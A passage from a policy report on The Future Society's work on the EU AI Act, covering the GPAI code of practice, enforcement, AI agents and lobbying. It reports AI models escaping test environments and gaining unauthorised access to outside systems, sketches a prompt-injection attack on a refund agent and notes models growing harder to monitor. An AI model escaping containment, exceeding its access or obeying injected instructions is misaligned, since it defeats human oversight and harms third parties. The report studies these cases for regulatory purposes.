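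They advised the Commission that it needed the companies' signatures less than it believed. The Act binds every provider on the EU market, and proving compliance by other means takes more work than following the code. The Commission could also adopt the code without the companies' agreement, perhaps in a stricter version, and make it the official measure of compliance for everyone. The Act allows this through an implementing act that gives a code "general validity". The obstacle would have been political, because national governments vote on such acts in committee, and in 2023 several had opposed any rules for models.

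The article's prediction about American courts is less convincing. Nemitz and Oueslati expected judges to treat a failure to follow the code as negligence and to award punitive damages for it. A court might well accept a recognised code as evidence of what a careful company does. But punitive damages usually require conduct much worse than carelessness, and a company that had declined a voluntary foreign code in favour of its own serious safety programme would have a decent defence.

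They also described a familiar pattern in which companies call a rule impossible and then comply with it. Google first claimed that it could not handle requests under the right to be forgotten, and now removes hundreds of thousands of items a year. Carmakers did much the same with emission limits. These cases are a good reason to check such objections before accepting them, but they don't show whether a particular measure in the code was workable. Finally, they argued that a clear standard of care would make the risks of GPAI models insurable and encourage European businesses to use the models. This resembles The Future Society's 2023 argument about unpredictable models.

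### What providers and the Commission answered

Industry had argued for a strong role before the drafting began. In an August 2024 paper for the Computer & Communications Industry Association, *The AIA Code of Practice*, Padova and Thess (2024) argued that the code would succeed only with broad and effective participation by providers, because the Act depends on the code to specify its obligations and the technology changes fast. This is hard to dispute, since the companies know best how their models work, but it doesn't justify showing them a text that others cannot see.

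By the third draft, the complaint was about the code's length and reach. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, an industry paper in the German parliament's lobbying register, welcomed some improvements, such as a transparency section closer to the Act. It found other provisions too complex, too rigid, beyond the Act's requirements or ahead of what the testing sector could deliver. It also argued that companies have a limited number of people who work on risk, and that measures of little value take their time away from more dangerous problems.

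The Disruptive Competition Project's *How to Finalise the GPAI Code*, also from the technology industry, warned that a code stricter than the Act would put signatories at a disadvantage. This is a weakness of voluntary codes, because companies that sign take on a burden that others avoid. Nemitz and Oueslati's proposal of general validity would remove that disadvantage by applying the code to everyone, though industry presumably wanted a different solution.

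The Commission described the process as inclusive and transparent, and said that the AI Office had also made the discussions with providers transparent. The chairs wrote in the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) that participants' feedback had led to "substantial changes", and asked for more. *Feedback to third draft of the AI Act's Code of Practice* (2025), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, praised the chairs' openness and thanked them for a workshop with civil society groups. But it dates from 1 April, three months before Nemitz and Oueslati wrote about the closing phase, so the two accounts do not really contradict each other.

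Other observers disagreed about how much the companies had gained. Küsters, in *Feedback on the Third Draft of the GPAI CoP*, written for the Centre for European Policy in Germany, feared that the influence of large American firms would turn the code into a document that merely legitimised what they already did. Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) was far more favourable and treated the process as a model for democratic decision-making about AI, with some cautionary tales. Flores Moleón (2026), in *How Brussels reproduces Silicon Valley technosolutionism*, compared the code with the Act and with EU ethics guidelines from 2019, and warned of regulatory capture, where regulated companies come to steer their regulator. The article's evidence is the language of the three documents, so it can show that the code gives companies a large role in governing safety,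 but not what anyone said in a meeting.

Politics had changed since the Act was adopted. In April 2025 the Commission published a plan to make Europe a leading "AI continent", partly by cutting red tape. EPRS (2025), the European Parliament's research service, thought this put the code in a difficult position. The chairs had to spell out what the Act required just as the Commission was promising to simplify such laws.

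### The final code, demand by demand

The July 2025 safety and security chapter has ten commitments, down from 16 in March, so industry got at least a shorter list. Developers must still assess four risks in every case: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Fundamental rights are not among them, but rights groups also gained something, because these rights are no longer on a list that a provider can simply skip. Gilbert + Tobin wrote that the final version "tries to split the difference".

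Under Measure 2.1, the provider first lists the risks that could come from its model, based on five types in Appendix 1.1: public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The appendix gives further examples, including discrimination, privacy, child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images. The provider then analyses the listed risks and decides which are systemic. The old dispute returns here, because one of the characteristics the provider has to consider is whether the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities. A provider that reads this narrowly can look at discrimination, conclude that it isn't systemic and stop there, though it still has to consider the risk and explain its process to the AI Office.

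Appendix 3.5 of the final code requires providers to use independent external evaluators, in addition to their own tests, unless the model is similarly safe to one already assessed or the provider has searched early and found nobody qualified. This goes beyond the Act's own requirements. Partnership on AI, a non-profit that took part in the drafting, welcomed the final text in *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice* and saw its own recommendations reflected in it. In *The EU GPAI Code of Practice*, the rights group WITNESS praised the code for requiring independent testing and third-party audits but regretted the absence of a more robust requirement for third-party evaluation. The effect of the requirement depends largely on how often providers use the exceptions.

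The table compares the final code with demands The Future Society signed or published in March and June, not with the five recommendations in *Closing the Gap*.

| Demand | Source | Final code | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| List risks to fundamental rights, child abuse material and intimate images as types of systemic risk | Joint letter | Appendix 1.1 lists or mentions all three; the four risks that every provider must assess do not include them | Partly met |
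| Make providers investigate risks instead of choosing from an optional list | Joint letter | Measure 2.1 requires a structured search, but the provider decides which risks are systemic | Largely met |
| Let outside assessors look beyond the risks a provider has selected | Joint letter | Appendix 3.5 ties outside evaluation to the systemic risks the provider has identified | Not met |
| Be ready to make the code the official measure for everyone, even without signatures | June article | The code came out as a voluntary tool; in August 2025 the AI Office and national governments assessed it as adequate, without general validity | Not met in 2025 |

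The code also covers how a company organises itself. In March, the Ada Lovelace Institute criticised the third draft for cutting back whistleblower protection. In the final text, one sign of a healthy risk culture is that a company does not retaliate against workers who take concerns about systemic risks to the authorities. This is part of Commitment 8, which also requires the provider to divide among its people the responsibilities for overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring those who manage it, and checking that the arrangements work. The provider must give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power.

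Some of this is still hard to interpret. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) interprets Commitment 8 using the methods lawyers apply to statutes. It found that the rule on dividing responsibilities most needed clarification, and it ends with a checklist for that rule. This finding lends some support to the companies that asked for a clearer text in 2025.

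Reactions in July divided along the same lines as the year before. Industry groups mostly found the code too restrictive, while civil society and safety groups found its drafters too deferential to technology companies, according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*. Leading members of Parliament were more favorable, calling it a compromise that kept the core protections despite intense lobbying.

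### Who signed

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had committed to signing by 30 July 2025, while Meta refused, according to *General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice (Working Groups 2, 3)*, a chronology of the process. The first group of 26 signatories included Aleph Alpha, which had fought the rules for models in 2023 along with Mistral. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show in another way that it meets the transparency and copyright duties.

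Signing the code has advantages. The Commission said it would place more trust in signatories and mainly check whether they keep their commitments. It can also take those commitments into account when it sets a fine. Companies that don't sign can expect more requests for information.

Nemitz and Oueslati had feared that the Commission would weaken the code to get companies to sign it. The long list of signatories is consistent with that fear, but equally consistent with their other argument, that a company would be worse off staying out than signing.

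## How does it want the rules enforced and applied to AI agents?

The Future Society wants the Commission to use its full enforcement powers over GPAI models and to check companies' claims for itself. It also wants clearer rules for AI agents, systems that plan and act with limited human direction. In 2025 it mostly explained how the AI Act already covers agents. By 2026, its staff were arguing that many of the Act's duties fit agents badly.

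### A GPAI model with software around it

In June 2025, The Future Society published *Ahead of the Curve: Governing AI Agents Under the EU AI Act*. Staes-Polet (2025) had presented the draft for The Future Society that April in a talk, *Governing AI Agents Under the EU AI Act*. Agents were spreading fast. About half of those listed in research indices had appeared in the second half of 2024, according to The Digital Transformation Playbook, a podcast that discussed the report.

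The argument treats an agent as a GPAI model plus "scaffolding", the software that lets the model reason in steps or use outside tools. Chapter V of the Act covers the model, and Chapter III covers the finished system if its use is high-risk. An agent that screens job applicants would fall under both chapters, while one that books restaurant tables would be subject only to Chapter V and the Act's bans and transparency rules. Staes-Polet called it an open question when an agent counts as high-risk, but expected many agents to qualify.

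Staes-Polet also described agents as systems that plan over long periods and act on the outside world. This description helps companies see new ways a model could cause harm, but it doesn't change which chapter applies.

A model provider therefore has to consider other people's agents as well as its own. Staes-Polet gave the example of AutoGPT, a program that turns a language model into an agent, and said in the talk that model providers should be liable in such cases. The Act gives providers duties that regulators can enforce, but leaves compensation for victims to other laws.

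The Future Society reviewed the literature and interviewed experts to find measures that could make agents safer, then matched them to articles of the Act. It sorted the measures into four classes: risk assessment, transparency tools, technical controls and human oversight. Model providers, system providers and deployers (the organisations that use a system) each have a role that depends on their expertise, money and information. To identify risks, for example, the model provider maps the broad ways harm could arise, the system provider works out specific scenarios, and the deployer may only have to fill in a form.

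Staes-Polet put particular responsibility on model providers because they have the most resources and technical knowledge. This makes sense for faults in the model itself, but much of the danger comes from an agent's access to things like bank accounts and databases, and the provider usually doesn't know which ones a customer has connected.

*New Report Urges EU to Clarify Governance of AI Agents* (Werner, 2025) wrongly attributes the report to the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank.

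### One refund and three companies

In *The EU AI Act and the New Rules for Building AI Agents*, the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), an industry body, gives the example of an agent that reads a customer's request and issues a refund within seconds. The company may later have to explain which model ran, what data it used, which policy allowed the payment and who could have stopped it.

Suppose an online shop buys such an agent from a software firm, which built it on another company's GPAI model. The four classes of measures might then look like this:

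| | Model provider | Software firm (system provider) | Shop (deployer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Tests how the model behaves when it can use tools | Works out how the agent could pay the wrong person or amount | Compares the agent's decisions with its refund policy |
| Transparency tools | Documents what the model can and cannot do | Tells customers that they are dealing with AI, and logs each action | Keeps the logs and explains disputed refunds |
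| Technical controls | Trains the model to resist hidden instructions | Builds in a payment limit and restricts access to accounts | Sets the limit and grants the access |
| Human oversight | Tells the software firm when the model needs supervision | Builds an approval step and a way to pause the agent | Names an employee to approve large refunds |

The Act requires only some of what the table lists. Every GPAI model provider must give the software firm adequate documentation, but only those with a model in the strict class must test for and reduce systemic risks. Refunds for ordinary purchases are not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, and using a powerful model does not change that, because the duties for an agent depend on its intended use. The software firm must avoid the banned practices and make sure customers know they are dealing with AI. The shop has very few duties under the Act.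 The rest of the table is good practice or a matter for other laws. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), a guide to compliance for agent providers, lists data protection, cybersecurity and product liability laws among those that can also apply.

The result is very different if a city uses a similar agent to decide who receives housing assistance, because access to public benefits is a high-risk use. The system provider has to meet the Act's full requirements for high-risk systems, including automatic logging of events. The city has to follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the agent, monitor it and keep the logs. It also has to assess the effects on fundamental rights before using the agent. The Digital Omnibus delayed these duties until 2 December 2027.

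Suppose a customer of the shop uses a prompt injection attack, hiding an instruction in a complaint about a €90 lamp, and the agent pays out €900. The money may be gone before an employee pauses the agent. If the model is in the strict class, its provider should have considered this kind of misuse. But the Act's cybersecurity requirements for AI systems apply only to high-risk systems, so the software firm has no duty under the Act to protect a refund agent from the attack.

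AI agents have already proved easy to exploit in practice. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude ran a small office vending machine. It sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them. A later version did better in Anthropic's own offices, but at the *Wall Street Journal* it lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5.

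### Why its staff now call the Act unready

Kathrin Gardhouse, like Oueslati, is a senior associate at The Future Society, and Noam Kolt teaches law and computer science at the Hebrew University. They published their paper in March 2026. Two months later, Gardhouse and Oueslati (2026) set out its main findings for a wider audience in *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents*, concluding that the Act applies to agents in principle but falls short in practice in five areas.

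The first area is performance. The Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate, which makes sense only if someone can tell right answers from wrong ones. An agent that allocates housing assistance has to balance speed, fairness and fraud prevention, and often no single answer is correct. The robustness requirement fits agents better, but it mostly covers technical backups. It is less suited to an agent whose objectives shift gradually, or one that fails only after weeks of use. This criticism applies mainly to open-ended work, since a shop with a clear refund policy can still count its agent's mistakes.

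Gardhouse and Oueslati object that only model providers have to deal with malicious use, while system providers have general cybersecurity duties. They add that the Act names older kinds of attack, such as corrupted training data and "adversarial examples", but not prompt injection. This gap may be smaller than they suggest, because the Act describes adversarial examples as inputs designed to make a model err, and a court could well decide that this includes the hidden instructions used in prompt injection.

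The privacy argument is stronger. The Act's data rules assume that a developer has a finished dataset and can protect it before release. But an agent collects new information as it works and carries it from one setting to another, for example from a user's medical emails to a conversation with an employer. Later uses therefore can't be judged against a single original purpose.

The fourth area, equity, covers two problems. The first is that well-resourced people benefit more from agents, which the Act addresses mainly through non-binding provisions. This is a weak criticism, because the Act is largely a product safety law. The second is that agents can repeat a bias across long chains of decisions. The Act's main tool against this is the fundamental rights impact assessment, which leaves out many private uses, including in employment. Gardhouse and Oueslati also want continuous monitoring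 instead of occasional assessments. The Act does require deployers to update the assessment when relevant facts change, but this depends on someone noticing the change.

The last area is human oversight. Article 14 of the Act requires a way to stop a high-risk system, but an agent may act faster than anyone can follow, and some of its actions can't be undone. Gardhouse and Oueslati argue that real control needs technical infrastructure, such as automatic logs and software that detects unusual behaviour. High-risk systems already have to log events automatically, though logs are more useful for explaining a mistake, such as a bad payment, than for preventing it.

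### Self-regulation, divided authority and scarce staff

The March paper also criticises the Act's reliance on codes and technical standards, because companies help to write the standards and have wide discretion in how they comply. This reliance could weaken the limits on agents.

Responsibility for enforcement is also split. In the refund example, the AI Office supervises the company that made the model, and national market surveillance authorities are responsible for the agent. If the agent makes a series of strange payments, each regulator may need information from the other to tell whether the model or the software around it is at fault. The Act avoids this problem when one company makes both the model and the system, since the AI Office can then supervise both.

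Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that governments can easily afford the expertise needed to enforce the rules on AI agents. They also think occasional inspections are unsuited to agents, because a regulator may need to follow an agent's behaviour over time and sometimes intervene. But continuous monitoring would be expensive and could give authorities access to a lot of private data. The group's concern about privacy is a reason to limit monitoring to the riskiest uses.

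The 2026 work keeps the 2025 report's legal conclusion that the Act applies to agents through both the model and the system, but revises its confidence that dividing the duties along the supply chain will be enough. The 2025 report put particular weight on model providers. The March paper warns that duties that depend on companies sharing information will not solve fragmented responsibility, and that rules built around separate models and systems will probably miss risks that appear only in use.

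The paper tells policymakers to "change course, and soon", but the May article asks for two things that the Act already provides for, rather than a new law. Technical standards should explain what human oversight, data management and accuracy mean for agents. The AI Office should tell providers of models with systemic risk which agentic uses they have to foresee, how to reduce the risk of losing control, and what to do about harm that arises only when several agents interact.

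Gardhouse and Oueslati write that the code of practice acknowledges the last of these risks but gives no guidance on reducing it. This criticism is slightly too harsh. Nugteren points out in *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems* that the code requires providers to evaluate whether models tend to collude or fail to coordinate, and that its safety measures include techniques for safe "ecosystems" of agents. Providers still have to work out what those techniques are.

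Guidance may not be enough for some products. Smith wrote a summary, also called *AI Agents Under EU Law*, without the paper's eight other contributors. In it, Smith argues that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts untraceably cannot currently meet the Act's requirements. On this reading, the Act is so strict that companies could not lawfully sell such agents for high-risk uses once the duties apply.

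### The Commission's answer

The European Commission is less concerned. Its help desk for the Act says in *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* that agents are not a separate legal category, but that the definitions of an AI system and a GPAI model are "sufficient to cover AI agents". The existing rules for AI systems and GPAI models therefore apply to agents.

According to the answer, a company may need to design safeguards into an agent to keep it from manipulating people or exploiting their vulnerabilities, which the Act bans. A model's autonomy and use of tools can determine whether the Commission places it in the strict class. Providers of models in that class must also consider agentic use when they manage risks, and the code of practice has several provisions on this.

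All of this agrees with what The Future Society wrote in 2025. Gardhouse and Oueslati do not dispute it either, since they complain only about how well the duties work once they apply. The Commission calls its views on agents preliminary and says it may develop further strategies. It has invited bids for technical help in evaluating the safety and security of agents. In November 2026, the Act's Advisory Forum, which brings together companies and civil society, discussed agents as a possible subject for its future advice.

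Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, took the view on 9 October that the existing rules were perfectly adequate for dealing with rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). That claim is easier to defend for agents that escape from an AI company than for agents in ordinary businesses, because the model rules already apply to the escaped agents and the Commission can enforce them. Most of the gaps that Gardhouse and Oueslati found are in the rules for high-risk systems, which have not yet taken effect.

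### What the Commission can do since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to investigate GPAI providers, order corrective measures and impose fines, as Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* explains. It can proceed roughly as follows:

1. It formally requests information, which the company is legally obliged to provide.
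2. If the company does not answer, it sends a further request and can then fine the company for its silence.
3. It can evaluate the model itself or have experts do so.
4. It can require the company to take specific measures, and can restrict the model or remove it from the market.
5. It can fine the company up to 3% of its yearly turnover for breaking the rules.

The Commission first used these powers in the last week of August. Virkkunen told Euractiv (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*) that some developers of the most advanced models had received requests, but did not name them. The Commission asked how they prevented people or AI from stealing their models, how much access they gave outside evaluators, and how they monitored models after release. It also asked more than 30 companies, many of which had published little or nothing about their training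 data, how they complied with copyright rules.

The requests followed two serious incidents. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked the model platform Hugging Face. Anthropic then reported that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily, but the office considered them insufficient and sent formal requests. A dpa-AFX news agency report, *KI-Angriffe* (2026), named the two companies on 9 October. By late November the Commission had also asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

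On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic that could open that month or in January. The Commission's spokesperson would confirm only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

The main legal obstacle is the Act's exemption for research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Both incidents happened during tests, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) asks whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment. But Article 55 also requires providers in the strict class to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's development. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could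 count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

Whether the Act applies may depend largely on which models were involved. A company would find it hard to argue that the Act did not apply to a model it already sold in Europe, but the exemption is a much better defence for an unreleased one. Reading the exemption broadly would leave a large gap, because companies often test their most capable models for months before anyone outside the company can use them.

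### The letter to the European Council

In November 2026, The Future Society, CeSIA (a French AI safety centre) and Pour Demain (a Swiss think tank) wrote an open letter asking for tougher enforcement. Two members of the European Parliament, Reinier van Lanschot and Lukas Sieper, joined them, as did researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Uuk (2026) summarises the letter in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* for the Future of Life Institute, a donor to The Future Society.

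The signatories wrote that systemic risk had changed dramatically during the year. They said that the latest models, especially Anthropic's Mythos, had acquired dangerous cyberattack abilities, and that AI systems had attacked European IT systems after their developers lost control of them. The claim about attacks on European systems went beyond what the Commission had publicly established, since the Commission was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic where the incidents had affected the EU.

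They first asked for full enforcement of the Act and the code of practice. They wanted the Commission to follow its information requests with the rest of its powers, from evaluating models to fining companies and removing models from the market. The letter went to the European Council of heads of state and government, although the Commission enforces the rules. National leaders can't order the Commission to fine a company, but they can give it political support against pressure from Washington, and their governments have a say in its budget.

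The second request was for the EU to build the capacity to verify what providers tell it, including how much compute they used and how their models performed in evaluations. The strictest duties still depend largely on companies' own declarations. This is probably the most useful of the three requests, because the others depend on it. The Commission cannot show that a company underestimated a risk if all its evidence comes from that company. Verification would also fix a weakness in The Future Society's 2023 tiers, which relied on a compute figure that outsiders could not easily check.

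Finally, the letter asked the EU to support Canada's proposal for an international Technology Stability Board for AI. The name recalls the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators but cannot bind them. A similar body for AI could help governments share information about incidents but could not stop a company from releasing a model.

The EU had already backed a Finnish and Norwegian initiative for an international body to monitor AI safety, which 20 other countries signed, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). The US government opposed international rules, arguing that they would hold back innovation. After the Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, the EU renewed its push for a global agreement, though Commission President Ursula von der Leyen expected that to take time.

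The signatories also argued that their measures would benefit European companies. The Future Society made a similar argument in 2023 about firms that build on other companies' models.

### The case for going slower

By contrast, nearly 50 European chief executives asked the Commission in July 2025 for a two-year "clock-stop" on parts of the Act, including the rules for general-purpose models. They warned that unclear and overlapping rules threatened Europe's competitiveness, according to Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door*. The Commission did not agree to a general delay at that stage, and the duties for providers of these models took effect as planned a month later.

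The argument returned in October 2026 in The54's *Europe cannot sleep through the AI revolution* (2026), an open letter from European entrepreneurs and scientists. They wrote that Europe was competing with a fraction of its rivals' capital and computing power, and that the gap was growing every quarter. Their first priority was "Simplification over Suffocation", but the other four were about things such as investment and talent, which suggests that even a much lighter Act would solve only part of the problem.

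The European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *Joint Letter* raised a more practical complaint on behalf of smaller firms, calling for enforcement to wait until companies had the tools to comply. When it was written, only 15 of the 45 technical standards the Act required had been published, and only eight of the 27 member states had designated market surveillance authorities. Small companies, unlike large ones, often cannot afford lawyers to deal with such uncertainty. Hacker and colleagues also found that standards and national authorities were slow to be put in place.

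Governments accepted much of this when they delayed the high-risk duties in 2026. The Council's announcement, reproduced in EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, traces the changes to two reports on Europe's economy, by Enrico Letta and Mario Draghi, and to leaders' later call for a "simplification revolution". The Future Society's staff also want the standards to be ready before the duties apply. Because of the delay, companies can use agents in hiring or education until December 2027 without meeting the high-risk requirements.

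The same argument is much weaker for the largest GPAI models, because their providers have had a code of practice to follow and a year to adapt without fines.

A better argument for restraint is that OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed the incidents, and heavy fines could lead other companies to investigate and disclose less. The Act's requirement to report serious incidents is meant to prevent this, but a regulator that relies on companies for its information may not notice a missing report. The Commission could reduce the problem by lowering fines for companies that disclose incidents promptly and raising them for companies that conceal them.

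## How does it reach EU officials?

The Future Society reaches EU officials mainly through its annual conference, meetings with the Commission and people who sit on official bodies. The most senior of these people is Nicolas Moës, who co-wrote the 2023 blueprint and later became head of the organisation. In 2026 Moës became vice-chair of the Scientific Panel, the group of experts that advises the AI Office.

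### The Athens Roundtable

The Athens Roundtable on AI and the Rule of Law brings officials together with companies, academics and civil society groups. ILSA's *The Athens Roundtable on AI and the Rule of Law 2021 Edition* (2021) announced two half-days at which participants would hear directly from policymakers and regulators. The 2023 edition took place in Washington, D.C. and online on 30 November and 1 December, according to IEEE-USA's *The Athens Roundtable* (2023). The next edition was in Paris. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, which took part, counted over 100 participants and said the aim was to propose concrete goals for France's AI summit in 2025.

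The seventh Athens Roundtable met in London on 4 December 2025, with 140 participants and the OECD and UNESCO as partners. The evening before, the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity, hosted a reception for the speakers in the House of Lords (*Cooperative AI at the Athens Roundtable 2025*, 2025).

The Future Society's *Facing the Stakes of AI Together* (2026) names 14 of the speakers at the London meeting. Only one, Juha Heikkilä, an adviser at the AI Office, worked for an EU institution, and none was a member of the European Parliament. The others included a United Nations envoy, a policy executive from Anthropic, and the president of the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, one of The Future Society's larger donors. This suggests the meeting was a way to reach many governments and companies at once, and only incidentally EU officials.

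The summary of the day counts the EU's code of practice among several "important steps forward", but adds that no jurisdiction can deal with AI's risks alone. It favours strengthening existing international forums over relying mainly on new ones. The Future Society's position seems to have shifted since then, because in its open letter of November 2026 it asked the EU to support a new international board.

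### What the closed sessions proposed for rules like the EU's

In the afternoon, participants split into two closed sessions under the Chatham House rule, which allows people to repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. The Future Society transcribed the discussions, removed the names and wrote a report on each. It included ideas that "gathered notable support", but did not claim consensus. Because The Future Society chose what to include, the reports are better evidence of what it thinks worth pursuing than of what any official in the room accepted.

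The larger session brought together 76 experts from 16 countries to discuss "red lines", limits that no AI system or developer should be allowed to cross. It built on a campaign that The Future Society had helped to launch around the UN General Assembly in September 2025. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) groups the proposals under seven headings:

- manipulation and children's safety
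- loss of control
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- cyberattacks
- AI control of critical infrastructure
- autonomous weapons and military escalation
- human rights and justice

The report mentions the EU only in passing, but several of its proposals would change how rules like the EU's work. Participants strongly agreed that models should have to be tested before release by evaluators independent of the industry. The EU's code already provides for this, with exceptions.

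Such testing could take the form of a licensing scheme. Governments would set the acceptable level of risk, licensed private bodies would check models against it, and a developer whose model failed could lose its permission to operate. But if developers can choose and pay their own certifiers, the certifiers have a reason to be lenient.

A more modest proposal was for regulators to check whether companies follow their own published safety policies. The Commission could do this soon, since the largest companies already have such policies. But it has the same weakness as the third draft of the code, because a company whose policy leaves out discrimination would not be assessed on it.

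Participants also wanted large AI workloads to be disclosed, with logs kept by the companies that rent out computing power. This would give regulators a source of information about training compute other than the developer, which the EU still lacks.

### Near misses and models still inside the company

The other session had 36 experts from 12 countries and dealt more directly with the AI Act. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* (2026) compares the Act's definition of a "serious incident" with broader ones. Under Article 3(49), serious harm must already have occurred, such as a death, serious damage to property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights. The OECD also has a category for hazards, which are circumstances that could plausibly lead to such harm. A model that escapes from a test environment but is caught before it causes harm would be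 a hazard under the OECD's definition, but probably not a serious incident under the Act's.

The report recommends compulsory reporting of severe incidents and voluntary channels for near misses. This seems sensible, because companies would otherwise have to report every odd result in testing. But the near misses a regulator most needs to hear about are those at the most advanced developers. Participants pointed out that voluntary systems tend to miss serious harms because companies fear lawsuits and bad publicity.

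The most far-reaching recommendation for the EU would require developers to document their internal use of models before release, along with their pre-release tests, and show the records to regulators in confidence. It covers internal use because dangerous behaviour often appears first inside the company. Officials would learn from these records which models were involved in the 2026 incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic and what the companies knew, but the records would not settle whether the Act's exemption for research and testing covers those incidents.

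Responsibility along the supply chain came up too. Under Article 25 of the Act, a firm that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the duties of its provider, but many firms lack the expertise to tell when a modification is substantial. A victim may then struggle to prove which company was at fault. The Commission's proposed AI Liability Directive would have made this easier by presuming a causal link in some cases. The Commission withdrew it in early 2025, months after The Future Society had listed it among its main EU files.

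Participants disagreed about how early governments should step in. Some wanted deployers to foresee plausible incidents and plan for them before putting a system into use, since some harms cannot be undone. Others thought such duties were speculative and hard to defend politically. The report favours the more cautious approach and recommends that developers adopt a formal policy for preventing serious incidents, modelled on those in other hazardous industries. It refers readers to The Future Society's earlier work on the EU for this idea. This suggests that the organisation also uses the Roundtable to test and promote its existing proposals.

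### Six meetings with commissioners' advisers

LobbyFacts lists seven meetings between The Future Society and senior Commission officials up to September 2024. Two of the entries are almost certainly the same meeting, because they share a date (24 August 2022), official and subject, and LobbyFacts warns of such duplicates. That leaves six meetings, all with members of a commissioner's cabinet (their team of political advisers).

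| Date | Official (commissioner) | Listed subject | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 August 2022 | Dimitri Lorenzani (Šefčovič) | Strategic foresight | The Council was still working on its position |
| 6 October 2023 | Werner Stengg (Jourová) | AI Act | Nine days after the blueprint |
| 23 November 2023 | Maurits-Jan Prinz (Breton) | AI Act | Four days after the Commission's compromise proposal |
| 30 November 2023 | Werner Stengg (Jourová) | AI Act | Eight days before the final deal |
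| 11 March 2024 | Werner Stengg (Vestager) | Implementation and the set-up of the AI Office | Two days before Parliament's vote |
| 27 June 2024 | Werner Stengg (Vestager) | Governance and implementation | A month before the call for participants in the code of practice |

The last meeting took place in Brussels. The others were online, including the one on 30 November 2023, the day The Future Society opened its Roundtable in Washington.

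The timing of the six meetings is more impressive than their number. Three took place in the last nine weeks before the December 2023 deal, when the rules for GPAI models were the hardest point in the negotiations. The subjects also follow the organisation's priorities, from the text of the Act in 2023 to its enforcement in 2024. With the equivalent of two full-time staff working on the EU, the organisation could evidently get meetings with the offices that mattered.

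The entries don't record what came of these conversations. Listing "AI Act" as the subject doesn't establish that GPAI models were discussed, although they probably were so soon after the blueprint. Five days after the meeting with Breton's adviser, the Spanish presidency circulated a text that kept binding duties for models, as The Future Society wanted, but set a far higher compute threshold than the organisation recommended in December. The text doesn't establish whether the meeting had any effect, because the presidency wrote it for the Council and the Commission's adviser may have had no part in those choices.

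The list is also incomplete. It covers only commissioners, their cabinets and directors-general, so it leaves out the less senior officials who draft much of the text. On its *Transparency register* page, the European Commission now promises information and minutes on meetings held by all staff in management posts, which would include more of the people who run the AI Office. The list also stops just before the first session on the code of practice, so it doesn't cover the period when The Future Society was writing to the chairs and criticising the Commission's contacts with American companies.

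Contacts with Parliament are harder to follow. None of The Future Society's four declared lobbyists had a Parliament access pass in September 2024, though they can meet members without one. Members publish their own meeting logs, but only slightly more than half do so in a way that can be reliably matched with the lobbying register, according to Transparency International EU's *Who really has the EU's ear* (2026). At least two members signed The Future Society's open letter in November 2026.

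The organisation's other work with officials, according to its register entry, includes interviews, "advisory activities", workshops, and memos on subjects such as regulatory sandboxes, the AI Office and Europe's capacity to benchmark models. The entry's list of laws the organisation follows ends with other AI files "upon request from policymakers", so officials apparently sometimes approach The Future Society first. The entry doesn't identify who asked or what they received. It also gives no sum for lobbying, because the register stopped requiring one from non-commercial organisations in September 2021.

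### National posts and standards committees

Some of the organisation's official connections come through national governments rather than Brussels. Yohann Ralle came from the French government. Moës held Belgium's seat on two AI standards committees until 2024, according to Foresight Institute's *Nick Moës*. The seat gave Moës a part in official technical work while the organisation was lobbying on the AI Act, which would rely on European standards.

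None of the four people who have led the European work is known to have moved to or from a job at an EU institution. The closest staff link is Amin Oueslati's June 2025 article, co-written with Paul Nemitz, a former Commission director.

### The vice-chair of the Scientific Panel

The Commission invited applications for the Scientific Panel from 16 June to 14 September 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. On 1 June 2026, the Commission announced that it had appointed 60 experts for two years (*AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). They include Moës, as well as Yoshua Bengio and Matthias Samwald, who both helped chair the drafting of the code's safety chapter.

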